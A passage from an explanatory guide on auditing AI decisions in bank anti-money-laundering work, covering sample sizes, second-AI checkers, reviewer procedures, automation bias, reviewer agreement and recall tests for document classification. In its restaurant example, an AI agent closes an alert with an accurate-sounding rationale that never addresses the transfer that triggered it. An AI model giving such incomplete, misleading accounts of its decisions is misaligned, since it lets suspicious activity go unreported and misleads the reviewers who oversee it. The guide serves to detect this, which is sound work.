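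With these stakes, he needs 373 correct closures if there are no errors, and about 200 more for each wrong closure. The freedom to stop therefore requires more reviews than a fixed sample, which would need only 299 if all were clean. However, an unlucky early error does not fail the system. If the true error rate is 0.2 per cent, the bank will need about 620 reviews on average. A fixed sample of 628 with two errors allowed would fail that system 13 per cent of the time.

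Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed a more powerful version for company accounts in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*. They run such a bet against every possible misstated share of the money and rule out each value once the bet against it has won enough money. The remaining values form an interval, and the auditor stops once it is narrow enough. Giving larger transactions a higher chance of selection let the audits end sooner in simulations with artificial data. A bank could use the method to estimate what share of the money in closed alerts belonged to wrongly closed ones. PricewaterhouseCoopers helped fund the work.

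Election auditors also have to decide when to stop checking. With the method in *RiLACS* (2021), they can certify a result as soon as every value in the confidence interval supports it, and can keep checking ballots for extra assurance without raising the risk of certifying a wrong result. A bank's reviewers must finish cases in the random order in which the bank drew them, because if they do the easy ones first, the bank may stop before anyone reaches the difficult ones.

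Pooling months is the easiest way to get a larger sample. If the invented bank reviews 600 closures from its largest stratum every month and finds three errors in three months, the error rate is still 0.17 per cent, as it would be with one error in a single month, but the upper end of the interval falls from 0.93 to 0.49 per cent. For the whole stratum, that upper end corresponds to about 292 wrong closures a month instead of 555.

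Pooling results from several months can hide a bad month. If a bank reviews 600 decisions a month and finds no errors in the first two months and six in the third, the pooled error rate is 0.33 per cent, although the latest month's rate is 1 per cent. The bank should show the monthly figures beside the pooled one, have a separate alarm for a changing rate, and start a new pool whenever the model changes. It should not quote its best month, because a system with a constant error rate of 1 per cent has a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one error-free sample in a year of monthly samples of 299.

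For most banks, a fixed monthly sample that allows one or two errors, plus a pooled figure each quarter, is probably enough. Sequential testing is worth the extra work when each review is expensive or when the bank needs a quick answer after a change. With any of these methods, the bank has to correct each wrong closure as soon as a reviewer finds it.

### Letting a second AI check every closure

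A second AI system can re-examine every closure, which no team of reviewers could do. Its verdicts also contain errors, so the share of closures it flags is not an estimate of the error rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine many machine verdicts with a small number of human ones. The bank has people review a random sample of the closures and measures how far the second system's flag rate on that sample exceeds the error rate the reviewers found. It then subtracts that difference from the system's flag rate across all closures.

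Suppose a bank has 60,000 closures and people review 2,000 of them at random. They find 20 wrong, or 1.0 per cent. In the same sample, the checker flags 22 closures: 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 6 that the reviewers consider right. It therefore overcounts the wrong closures by 2, or 0.1 per cent of the sample. The checker also flags 696 of the 58,000 unreviewed closures, or 1.2 per cent. Subtracting the overcount gives a corrected estimate of 1.1 per cent, or 660 wrong closures out of 60,000.

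The gain is in the width of the interval. With human reviews alone, the margin is 1.96 × √(σ²ᵧ ÷ n), where σ²ᵧ is the variance of the human verdicts (1 for wrong, 0 for right) and n is the number of reviews. That comes to 0.44 percentage points either way. With the checker, the margin is:

1.96 × √(σ²_d ÷ n + σ²_f ÷ N)

Here σ²_d is the variance of the difference between the checker's and the reviewers' verdicts on the same closure, σ²_f is the variance of the checker's verdicts, and N is the number of closures that only the checker examined, which is 58,000. The second term is tiny because N is large, and the first depends on how often the checker and the reviewers disagree. They disagreed on 10 of the 2,000 closures they both examined, which gives a margin of 0.32 points. Reviewers working without the checker would need about 3,700 reviews to match that margin.

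With errors this rare, the checker helps only if it disagrees with the reviewers fewer times than they find errors. Here it helps, because it disagrees 10 times and they find 20 errors. But a checker that uses the same underlying language model as the software that closed the alerts, or reads the same incomplete customer records, will tend to miss the same cases. If it catches only 4 of the 20 wrong closures and still raises 6 false flags, it disagrees with the reviewers 22 times (16 missed errors plus 6 false flags), and the margin grows to 0.46 points, which is worse than with no checker.

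The estimate is still sound in that case, because human reviewers find the errors in their sample that both systems missed. A bank that dropped the human sample and relied on this checker would estimate the error rate at about 0.5 per cent, half the rate its reviewers found. The human reviews must therefore include closures that the checker marked correct.

*PPI++* (2023) multiplies the checker's verdicts by a weight that depends on how well they match the human ones, so a useless checker gets a weight near zero. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the right weight ensures that the variance is never higher than with human verdicts alone. For the checker with the shared blind spots, the best weight is about 0.4 and the margin is 0.42 points. The weighting keeps this checker from making the estimate less precise, but the improvement is hardly enough to justify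 checking 60,000 closures.

These methods also require that the bank has not trained or adjusted the checker on the same human verdicts it uses for the correction, because the checker would then appear more accurate on the sample than it is elsewhere. Setting some reviews aside for training solves this but leaves fewer for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) describes a way to use the reviews for both purposes that consistently gave more precise results than splitting them.

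The sample must also contain enough errors. The margins above use a large-sample approximation, which fails for the invented bank's one error in 600, where it would give an interval extending below zero. Strata with only a handful of errors need exact intervals like those in the earlier table.

The checker is often more useful for choosing what to review. In the example it flagged 718 closures, of which about 520 were wrong, judging from the sample. If people reviewed all 718 and drew the remaining 1,282 of their 2,000 reviews at random from the unflagged closures, the margin would be roughly 0.24 points, narrower than that of the corrected estimate. More importantly, they would find and correct more than 500 wrong closures instead of 20. This again depends on a checker with different blind spots, since the poorer one would leave most of the wrong closures unflagged.

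### Defending the number

A bank that reviews 1,400 closures a month should be able to explain to an examiner or auditor how it derived that number from the risk. It can prepare the explanation as follows.

1. Define the closures that the number covers, by period, model version and stratum. List the kinds of alert for which sampling is unacceptable, and review all of those.
2. Set the tolerable error rate for each stratum. State it also as a number of missed cases a month and as a share of the alerts that deserve investigation. Have a senior executive outside the team that runs the software approve it.
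3. Choose the confidence level and the number of errors allowed. Check that a system as good as the bank believes its own to be would usually pass.
4. Calculate the reviews needed and compare them with the staff available. At 20 minutes each, 1,400 reviews take about 467 hours, or three full-time reviewers. If the bank has only two, it can let the software close fewer alerts or ask the executive to accept a higher limit. It should not quietly cut the sample and keep the limit.
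5. Write down, before drawing the sample, when reviewers may stop, whether they may extend it and what will happen if the system fails.
6. Count cases that reviewers could not resolve as errors when testing against the limit. The PCAOB ordinarily requires the same of auditors who cannot test an item. If the system passes only when the bank leaves those cases out, the bank has not shown that it passes.
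7. Repeat the calculation when the volume, the model or the limit changes, and keep the old versions.

The resulting statement for the invented bank's largest stratum could read: "In October the software closed 60,000 alerts that had neither warning sign. Reviewers checked a random sample of 600 and found one wrong closure. If the reviewers were right, the error rate was below 0.79 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The limit we set in September is 1 per cent."

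## Reviewing a closed alert and measuring the reviewers

A bank's upper bound on its error rate holds only if its reviewers judged the sampled closures correctly. A reviewer can miss a wrong closure by trusting the AI's account, by working from an incomplete file or by being less strict than colleagues about what counts as suspicious. The bank can reduce these errors by setting the order in which reviewers work, and it can measure those that remain.

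### Reviewing one alert

The reviewer should reach a decision before reading the AI's reasons.

1. Read the trigger. The reviewer notes which rule or model raised the alert and on which payments, and writes down the question it poses, such as "Why did this money leave a day after it arrived?"
2. Rebuild the facts from the source systems. The reviewer pulls the payments, customer file, counterparties and earlier alerts as they stood when the AI closed the alert.
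3. Decide whether to close or escalate, give reasons and lock the answer.
4. Open the AI's decision and rationale.
5. Compare the two. The reviewer checks the AI's claims against the records and asks whether the rationale answers the question from the first step. A reviewer who has a change of mind adds a second answer and cites the record that prompted it. The first answer stays on file.
6. Classify any difference.

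The second step takes the most time, so a bank in a hurry will be tempted to skip it. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against UBS Financial Services, a US brokerage, reports that in a one-month sample, more than 5 per cent of foreign-currency wires had not reached the firm's monitoring system, and roughly another 12 per cent lacked certain details about the counterparty. A reviewer who works only from that system's files is missing the same data as the software that closed the alert.

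Hiding the AI's decision achieves little if the AI closed every alert in the queue. The bank should mix in some alerts that the AI escalated and exclude those alerts when it calculates the error rate for closures.

Reviewers should judge the closure on what the bank knew, or could have looked up, at the time. If the police arrest the customer a month later, the bank should reopen the alert, but the arrest doesn't make the original closure wrong.

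### A fluent rationale that skips the reason for the alert

Suppose the restaurant owner's company receives €48,000 from a firm that has never paid it before, and €47,500 leaves the next morning for a third company abroad. A rule for pass-through activity, meaning money that leaves an account almost as soon as it arrives, raises an alert. An AI agent closes it with this rationale:

"The customer has run a restaurant for six years. Card takings and cash deposits are in line with the season, payments to food suppliers are regular, and a search found no negative news. The activity is consistent with the customer's profile."

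The facts about the restaurant are all correct, but the agent never mentions the €48,000 transfer. A reviewer who starts with the rationale could check the takings, the suppliers and the news search, find them accurate and agree with the closure. If the reviewer starts with the trigger instead, they look for the purpose of the transfer, find no invoice or contract, and learn from the company register that the sender was only seven weeks old. They escalate the alert and then see that the agent's rationale doesn't address the transfer.

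Human investigators also sometimes fail to address the main concern behind an alert. At UBS, according to FinCEN, an investigator did not meaningfully analyze signs of pass-through activity on a Mexican customer's account, although pass-through was the main reason a colleague had escalated the alert. On a Venezuelan institution's account, the main concern was that the senders of certain wires were unknown, and the investigator never identified them. Berkovic reports that the order, which carried a $125 million penalty, requires an assessment of how second-level investigators handle concerns first-level reviewers pass to them.

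### Classifying the findings

The same closure can lead to different findings, depending on what the reviewer discovers.

| Finding | Meaning | In the restaurant case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | The AI should have escalated the alert | Nothing explains the €48,000 |
| Right outcome on insufficient evidence | The closure was correct, but the AI had not gathered enough to know that | The reviewer finds a loan agreement and an invoice for kitchen equipment, neither of which the agent opened |
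| Poor record | The closure was correct and the AI had the evidence, but left it out of its account | The agent opened both documents and mentioned neither |
| Fault in data or rule | Something went wrong before the AI decided | The payment feed dropped the sender's name |

A data or rule fault can accompany any of the other three findings, so the review form needs one field for the outcome and another for the cause. If the feed dropped the sender's name and the agent wrongly closed the alert as a result, the reviewer should record a wrong outcome and a data fault as its cause. Recording only the data fault would leave a missed case out of the error rate.

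Sometimes the explanation used to close an alert can suggest that the customer's file is wrong. UBS had a customer on file as a low-risk professor living in the United States. Staff closed two alerts on transfers from his Russian bank account without further investigation, because public reports said he worked at a Russian university. Those reports conflicted with his file, but UBS did not notice the change in his circumstances for more than eight years, according to FinCEN.

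Berkovic uses a similar scheme with an additional class for missed deadlines and other process failures. He reserves his most serious class, critical findings, for cases where the bank should have filed a SAR. This class is narrower than wrong closures, because analysts investigate many alerts that never lead to a SAR. A bank should therefore not compare its count of wrong closures with another bank's count of critical findings.

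### Why one pass mark hides wrong closures

Many review forms record only a pass or a fail. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 closures in March and fail 70, of which 10 had a wrong outcome and 60 had a poor record. In April they check another 1,000 and again fail 70, but 30 had a wrong outcome and 40 had a poor record. The pass rate is 93 per cent in both months, although the number of wrong closures found has tripled.

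A points system can be worse. If only one of a form's ten points is for the outcome, the restaurant closure could score nine and pass despite having the wrong outcome.

AI makes this problem worse because language models write tidy records whether or not their decisions are right. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) had seven language models judge synthetic transactions, then audited 1,000 of the written outputs. Simple checks on the wording passed 84.5 per cent of the outputs with correct verdicts, but also 56.2 per cent of those with incorrect ones. The verdicts were hardly better than flagging every transaction, perhaps partly because the prompts did not explicitly identify which transaction to judge.

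### Reviewers who see the AI's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. There is little direct evidence of it in anti-money-laundering work, and *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a literature review, calls the lack of research on the human side a critical gap.

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) reports on 23 interviews conducted at a European bank between August 2020 and August 2021. The bank was testing a model that scored alerts from 1 to 100. In one arrangement, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts and a dedicated team checked those closures. In the other, investigators saw the score and made the decision. One investigator said that knowing an alert's priority "absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert".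 Gerlings and Constantiou suggest either hiding the score or adding an explanation in terms that investigators use. The interviews show that some investigators felt influenced, but they don't show how often this led to a wrong decision.

*ObjectivAIze: Measuring Performance and Biases in Augmented Business Decision Systems*, an online study by IBM researchers, measured how a recommender system's advice affects people's decisions. The researchers intended to apply the work to filtering compliance alerts. People working alone were right 72 per cent of the time, the recommender alone 75 per cent, and people who saw its recommendations 76 per cent. But when the recommender was wrong, seeing its advice made people's decisions 5 per cent worse. Of the five ways of presenting the advice that the study compared, people resisted wrong advice better when they could choose whether to see it.

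Most of the evidence comes from other fields. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent, then did so again with an AI's advice. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Under time pressure they abandoned correct answers about as often, but their estimates were further off. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice therefore does not fully protect a reviewer who can still change the answer, so the bank should keep the first answer and ask for evidence before accepting a second.

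Effort also affects reviewers' decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Some review forms let a reviewer agree with the AI in one click but require a page of text to disagree. A bank should make agreeing and disagreeing take equal effort.

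Experienced staff may be less susceptible to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs, which included all four that found no bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60 per cent lower than the public's, after adjustment for differences such as age and performance in practice rounds.

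A bank can test its reviewers on cases with known answers by showing them the AI's answer first in a random half of the cases. If the reviewers miss more wrong closures in that half, the order affects their reviews at that bank.

### When the AI's reasons help

Some would object that hiding the AI's rationale from reviewers wastes useful work. The rationale can help a reviewer find the relevant invoice in a minute, and it may include something the reviewer would overlook.

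There is evidence that AI helps people who do this kind of work. In a master's dissertation, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Bagashvili (2025) tested 52 anti-money-laundering staff at a Georgian bank in October and November 2025. The tasks were reviewing a contract in Slovak, summarising a company from a Russian document, searching for negative news and checking the background of a would-be customer. Each person did two tasks with AI and two without, and a second group used AI on the opposite two. Average accuracy was 0.839 with AI and 0.783 without, and a task took 13.8 minutes with AI and 28.5 without. These figures need some caution because the dissertation's abstract and methods chapter describe different designs. None of the tasks involved reviewing alerts, and two involved foreign-language documents, with which language models are especially helpful.

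In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators at a financial technology company rated AI-written SAR drafts. They put the drafts' completeness at 70 per cent and the time saved at 61 per cent. The system's developers ran the evaluation.

Both studies measured how well AI helps people produce work, but not whether people notice when the AI's finished decision is wrong, which is the reviewer's job. A reviewer who opens the rationale in the fourth step can still learn from it. If the agent found the loan agreement and the reviewer did not, the reviewer can cite it and change the answer. A bank could save time by giving reviewers the AI's list of retrieved records at the start, without its conclusion, but reviewers who relied on that list would probably miss whatever the AI had missed.

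### Whether reviewers agree with each other

In blind double review, two people review the same closure without seeing each other's answers. Suppose two reviewers at the invented bank each check the same 400 closures.

| | Reviewer B: right closure | Reviewer B: wrong closure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: right closure | 380 | 5 |
| Reviewer A: wrong closure | 7 | 8 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 388 of 400 closures, or 97 per cent. That is only slightly more than the 385, or 96 per cent, on which they would have agreed if B had approved every closure without opening a file. Of the 20 closures that at least one of them judged wrong, they agreed on only eight.

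Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each reviewer gives each answer. Reviewer A called 385 closures right and B called 387 right, so by chance both would say "right" in 0.9625 × 0.9675 = 93.1 per cent of cases. Both would say "wrong" in another 0.1 per cent, so pₑ is 93.2 per cent. Kappa is (0.970 − 0.932) ÷ (1 − 0.932), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, which is what the reviewer who approved everything would get.

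Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all cases have the same answer. In *AStockArena* (2026), a study of AI agents that make investment decisions, two sets of labels for the same 1,293 records agreed 94.4 per cent of the time on one criterion, but kappa was only 0.48. Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance but is less sensitive to a dominant answer, was 0.94. A bank should therefore report the four counts in the table alongside any coefficient.

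Berkovic says that almost nobody measures how often reviewers of money-laundering alerts agree, so the nearest figures come from other fields. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) asked clinicians to judge alerts about patients. In one of the five groups, pairs of clinicians agreed on the first question in 61 to 73 per cent of cases, with a kappa between 0.23 and 0.45. If bank reviewers agreed that rarely, the measured error rate would depend heavily on who reviewed the alerts.

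Agreement between reviewers can improve with practice. *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022) describes ten people who labelled the same 50 documents, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines, then repeated this with two more sets of 50. Their agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then to 0.88, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people. Berkovic recommends similar calibration sessions for bank reviewers and says they usually reveal that the scoring rules were ambiguous.

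When two reviewers disagree, as they do in 12 cases in the example, a senior investigator should decide the case without knowing who gave which answer. The investigator should also record why they disagreed, because a reviewer who overlooked a payment may need training, while two reviewers who read the policy differently need a clearer policy. Some of the cases on which the reviewers agreed should be checked by the investigator too, because both may have made the same mistake.

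### Planted cases with known answers

Two reviewers who agree can both be wrong, so a bank also needs to test reviewers on cases whose answers it already knows. It can mix these cases into the ordinary queue without identifying them to the reviewers. For examples of wrong closures, the bank can use alerts that an earlier review found the AI had wrongly closed, or it can take old cases that led to a SAR and rewrite them as if the AI had closed them. For examples of correct closures, it should use alerts that at least two senior investigators have examined and cleared.

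The bank can then measure the reviewers' sensitivity, which is the share of wrong closures they recognise as wrong, and their specificity, which is the share of right closures they accept as right. If reviewers recognise 35 of 50 planted wrong closures, their sensitivity is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 55 to 82 per cent.

Someone outside the review team should prepare the planted cases and remove dates or names that would reveal them. The bank has to exclude these cases from the real error rate and make sure nobody files a second SAR on an old case. It also has to replace them regularly, because reviewers remember cases and talk about them with each other. Berkovic suggests a related tool, a set of real alerts that people reinvestigate without seeing the original decision, and warns against using that set to tune the system.

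Planted wrong closures are probably easier to spot than average, because the bank could only choose from errors that someone had already caught. The reviewers' measured sensitivity is therefore likely to be too high.

### Correcting the error rate for reviewers' mistakes

The observed error rate includes the wrong closures that reviewers recognised and the right closures that they mistakenly called wrong:

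observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers check a simple random sample of 2,000 closures and call 24 wrong, an observed rate of 1.2 per cent. Their sensitivity is 0.70 and their specificity is 0.995. The corrected rate is (0.012 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.007 ÷ 0.695, or about 1.0 per cent, which means about 20 of the 2,000 closures were wrong. Reviewers caught 14 of them, missed six, and called about 10 correct closures wrong.

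The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out here, but a small change in specificity upsets the balance.

| Specificity | Right closures called wrong, per 1,000 | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 0.999 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 0.995 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 0.990 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 0.985 | 15 | Below zero |

Changing the specificity by half a percentage point, from 0.995 to 0.990, cuts the corrected rate by more than two thirds. Sensitivity has much less effect, with the corrected rate only falling from about 1.3 to 0.9 per cent across the whole interval from 55 to 82 per cent. Specificity matters more because nearly all closures are right, so wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them produces as many findings as the real errors do. If the corrected rate comes out below zero, which is impossible for a real error rate, either chance has distorted the sample or the specificity figure is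 wrong.

Measuring specificity precisely enough takes many planted cases. To show that it is above 0.995, reviewers would have to accept 598 closures known to be right without a mistake. It is less work to have a senior investigator check every closure that a reviewer calls wrong, which in the example means 24 extra investigations. If the investigator correctly rejects the 10 mistaken findings and keeps the other 14, specificity is effectively 1 and the estimate is 0.7 per cent ÷ 0.70, which is again 1.0 per cent. The bank should put planted cases through the same two stages, because an investigator who rejects correct findings lowers the sensitivity of the whole process.

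Sampling error remains after the correction. With 24 findings in 2,000 reviews, the observed rate has an interval of about 0.8 to 1.8 per cent. The corrected interval is about 0.4 to 1.8 per cent, even if the bank knows its reviewers' sensitivity and specificity exactly. If the sample is stratified and reviewers do better on some kinds of alert than on others, the bank should correct each stratum before weighting.

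If reviewers recognise only 70 per cent of wrong closures, ruling out an error rate of 1 per cent requires a sample of 427 closed alerts with no errors found, up from 299.

### Workload and near-zero disagreement

Deciding each case independently takes longer than reading a rationale and agreeing with it. In Bagashvili's experiment, the tasks without AI took between 6 and 60 minutes. If each review took 28 minutes, close to the experiment's average, the invented bank's 1,400 monthly reviews would need about 650 hours instead of the 467 it budgeted at 20 minutes each. Reviewing a tenth of them twice would add another 65 hours.

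If the bank doesn't provide those hours, reviewers may quietly examine less than they were assigned. Berkovic describes a new employee at the brokerage Canaccord Genuity who had to review a daily report of 50,000 lines. With no guidance from a supervisor, the employee chose filters by trial and error until the report was manageable, and didn't consider whether the remaining lines still covered the activity the report was meant to detect.

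The bank should look at the spread of review times as well as the average. A simple alert may take five minutes, but a reviewer who finishes every case in five minutes is probably not rebuilding the facts. The bank can check the source systems' access logs to see whether the reviewer opened the payments and the customer file. A strict time target would encourage reviewers to skip this work.

Another possible warning sign is a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the AI. Berkovic notes that this may indicate rubber-stamping. It may also mean that the AI makes few mistakes. If 0.5 per cent of closures are wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 closures a month will find no wrong ones in about 61 per cent of months. MongoDB's technology officer writes in the Business Times that a human checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene.

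A bank can use planted cases to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of wrong closures has about a 0.2 per cent chance of missing five planted ones in a row. If a reviewer approves all five, then very probably either the reviewer is not investigating or the cases are much harder than the bank thought.

The bank can use the correction formula to check the whole team. Reviewers with a specificity of 0.995 would call about 0.5 per cent of closures wrong even if the AI never made a mistake. If they call only 0.1 per cent wrong over several thousand live reviews, their behaviour has changed since the bank measured them. They may have become better at recognising correct closures, or they may have stopped looking. The bank can tell which from the share of planted wrong closures they caught in the same months.

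## Reviewing document classification

Document classification software can put a document in the wrong class or leave it out of the right one. The harm depends on how the bank later uses the label.

| Documents | Example of a wrong label | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Identity papers | An expired residence permit filed as a passport | The system marks the customer as identified, and nobody checks the permit |
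| Proof of funds | A loan offer filed as a payslip | The bank counts borrowed money as earnings and skips its check on where the money came from |
| Trade documents | A bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for cargo, filed as an invoice | Nobody compares the ship and ports with the sanctions lists |
| Loan files | A mortgage deed filed as a general enquiry | The bank destroys the deed while the loan is still running |
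| Correspondence | A court order filed as a general enquiry | The deadline for complying passes |
| Correspondence | A doctor's letter filed as a general enquiry | Staff who have no need to see it can open it |

The review form needs separate fields for classification and extraction because software can get either one right and the other wrong. For example, it can classify a payslip correctly but misread the salary.

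Accuracy figures for extracting data from documents and for classifying them are not interchangeable. In *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested extraction on 120 real customer documents at OCBC, a Singapore bank. Their best system read 87 per cent of the fields correctly, but that figure doesn't measure how often software would mistake a payslip for an audit report.

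### Counting errors class by class

Suppose a bank receives 50,000 documents in a month, and 500 of them are legal orders, such as court orders to freeze an account. The software classifies 300 of the legal orders correctly, but files 50 as complaints and 150 under "other". It makes no other mistakes. In the table, each row is a true class and each column is the class the software assigned.

| True class | Assigned: legal order | Assigned: complaint | Assigned: other | Total | Recall |
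|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | 300 | 50 | 150 | 500 | 60% |
| Complaint | 0 | 4,500 | 0 | 4,500 | 100% |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 100% |
| Total | 300 | 4,550 | 45,150 | 50,000 | |
| Precision | 100% | 98.9% | 99.7% | | |

Recall is the share of documents belonging to a class that the software assigned to it, so for legal orders it is 300 ÷ 500, or 60%. Precision is the share of documents assigned to a class that belong in it, so for complaints it is 4,500 ÷ 4,550, or about 99%.

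Accuracy, the share of all documents labelled correctly, is 49,800 ÷ 50,000, or 99.6 per cent, even though two in five legal orders never reached the lawyers.

Whether recall or precision matters more depends on what the label triggers. Recall matters more for legal orders, because a missed order has a deadline, while a complaint sent to the lawyers by mistake only wastes a few minutes. Precision may matter more for passports. If the label "passport" marks a customer as identified, the dangerous documents are those wrongly labeled as passports, which the bank finds by sampling documents with that label.

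### The elusion test

To estimate recall, the bank has to look for legal orders among the 49,700 documents it filed elsewhere. The elusion rate is the share of those documents that are legal orders, here 200 ÷ 49,700, or 0.4 per cent. The elusion test, which estimates this rate from a sample, comes from lawsuits in which one side has to hand over relevant documents and uses software to find them among millions. An explainer from ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in such searches, describes the sample as a random draw from the documents that nobody plans to hand over or review. A bank can adapt the test as follows.

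1. Write down what belongs to the class, including the borderline cases.
2. List every document that ended up outside the class. Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, a software vendor's instructions for lawyers, builds this list from untagged documents with scores between zero and the cut-off. A bank should also include documents that a clerk labelled, if it wants to know whether legal orders reach the lawyers by any route.
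3. Draw a random sample from the list. The bank should size it by how many missed documents it could accept.
4. Add a random sample of documents from inside the class, shuffle the two together and hide the labels, as in a review of closed alerts.
5. Have someone who knows the subject decide from the page image whether each document belongs to the class.
6. Divide the misses by the number of documents sampled from outside the class, and multiply by the size of the list to estimate how many the bank missed in total.
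7. Estimate recall as the correct documents in the class divided by those documents plus the estimated misses.
8. Read the misses. Two orders from the same court, in a format the software has never recognised, call for a wider search whatever the rate.

A random 500 of the 49,700 would contain, on average, only two missed orders. If reviewers find exactly two, the bank estimates that it missed 199, which gives the correct recall of 60 per cent. But the 95 per cent interval runs from about 24 missed orders to more than 700, so recall could be anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent. The sample also has a 13 per cent chance of containing no missed orders, and even that result would be compatible with almost 300 missed orders and a recall of 50 per cent.

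Recall of at least 90 per cent means the bank missed no more than 33 orders. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, it would need about 4,200 reviews without a miss, compared with the 500 in the example.

An elusion rate also means little on its own. If legal orders were far more common and the software had correctly found 5,000, an elusion rate of 0.4 per cent among the other 45,000 documents would mean 180 misses and a recall of about 97 per cent. A vendor who quotes a low elusion rate should also say how many documents of that class the software found.

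### How courts judge a search

American courts have argued about this test for years, mostly about where the sample should come from. Magistrate Judge Gilbert's 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* contains a widely copied protocol. It requires a random sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that the review had marked as relevant, 500 that people had marked as irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them. A lawyer who knows the case judges all 3,000 without seeing the earlier markings.

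The order describes a recall of 70 to 80 per cent as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of" an adequate review. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important and new, or repeat what the search already found.

Sampling only the excluded documents can make recall look far higher than it is. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a hypothetical search in which people marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and software excluded another 4 million. A sample of the excluded documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76 per cent. Samples of the other two groups then show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant actually are, and that people wrongly rejected 300,000. Recall is therefore 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37 per cent.

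Real searches have shown gaps of this kind. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit, according to ACEDS. In one comparison, estimated recall was 91 per cent with the elusion-only method and 55 per cent with the fuller sample. The arithmetic holds even though Maura Grossman, a co-author of the study, also wrote the Broiler Chicken protocol, and the ACEDS article's author advises plaintiffs, who tend to want stricter checks.

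Some judges have accepted the argument. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025) describes a case over insulin prices in which Express Scripts, which manages drug benefits, proposed an elusion sample that left out documents people had already checked. The judge was concerned that the resulting recall figures would be opaque and ordered the Broiler Chicken method. The matter is not settled everywhere. The *Joint Status Report* (2026), from litigation involving the payments company Zelis, describes competing protocols that the two sides had submitted on points including validation of the software's search.

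A bank can use the same sampling method, but it would be a mistake to accept finding only 70 to 80 per cent of the relevant documents. Lawyers can usually manage without a fifth of the relevant emails if those emails repeat the rest, but each missed freezing order concerns a different account.

### Sampling by class, confidence and source

A simple random sample of 500 from the month's 50,000 documents would contain about three that the software labelled as legal orders. The bank therefore needs to sample each assigned class separately, at least where a wrong label does real harm, and weight the results as it would for strata of closed alerts. A sample from one class measures that class's precision, but estimating its recall also requires reviewers to look for missed documents in samples from all the other classes.

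Confidence scores can greatly narrow the search for missed documents. Most classifiers score every possible class, so the bank can pick out the documents for which "legal order" came second. Suppose there are 2,000 of these, including 150 of the 200 missed orders. Reviewing all 2,000 would recover those 150 and raise recall from 60 to 90 per cent. The other 50 orders are among the 47,700 documents for which "legal order" ranked lower, and the bank still needs a random sample of those to estimate how many orders it has missed.

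Reviewers should also stratify the sample by document source, because software that reads branch scans well may do badly on phone photographs. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited the standard public test for document classifiers, a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 classes from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Models that use only the page image lost 14 to 28 percentage points of accuracy on documents from other sources, while models that read the text lost 3 or 4. Changing the program that converts the image to text changed accuracy by 4 to 8 points, even with the same classifier. A bank that switches text-recognition programs should therefore start a new sample, as it would after replacing the classifier.

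### Checking whether confidence matches accuracy

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. To test this, the bank groups documents by confidence band, has people review a random sample from each band, and compares the share of correct labels with the average reported confidence. In an invented example, the software files 20,000 documents on its own and sends anything below 80 per cent confidence to a clerk.

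| Confidence band | Documents | Average stated confidence | Correct in sample | Measured accuracy | Wrong labels implied by confidence | Wrong labels estimated from sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and above | 16,000 | 99.7% | 392 of 400 | 98% | 48 | 320 |
| 90 to 99% | 3,000 | 96% | 184 of 200 | 92% | 120 | 240 |
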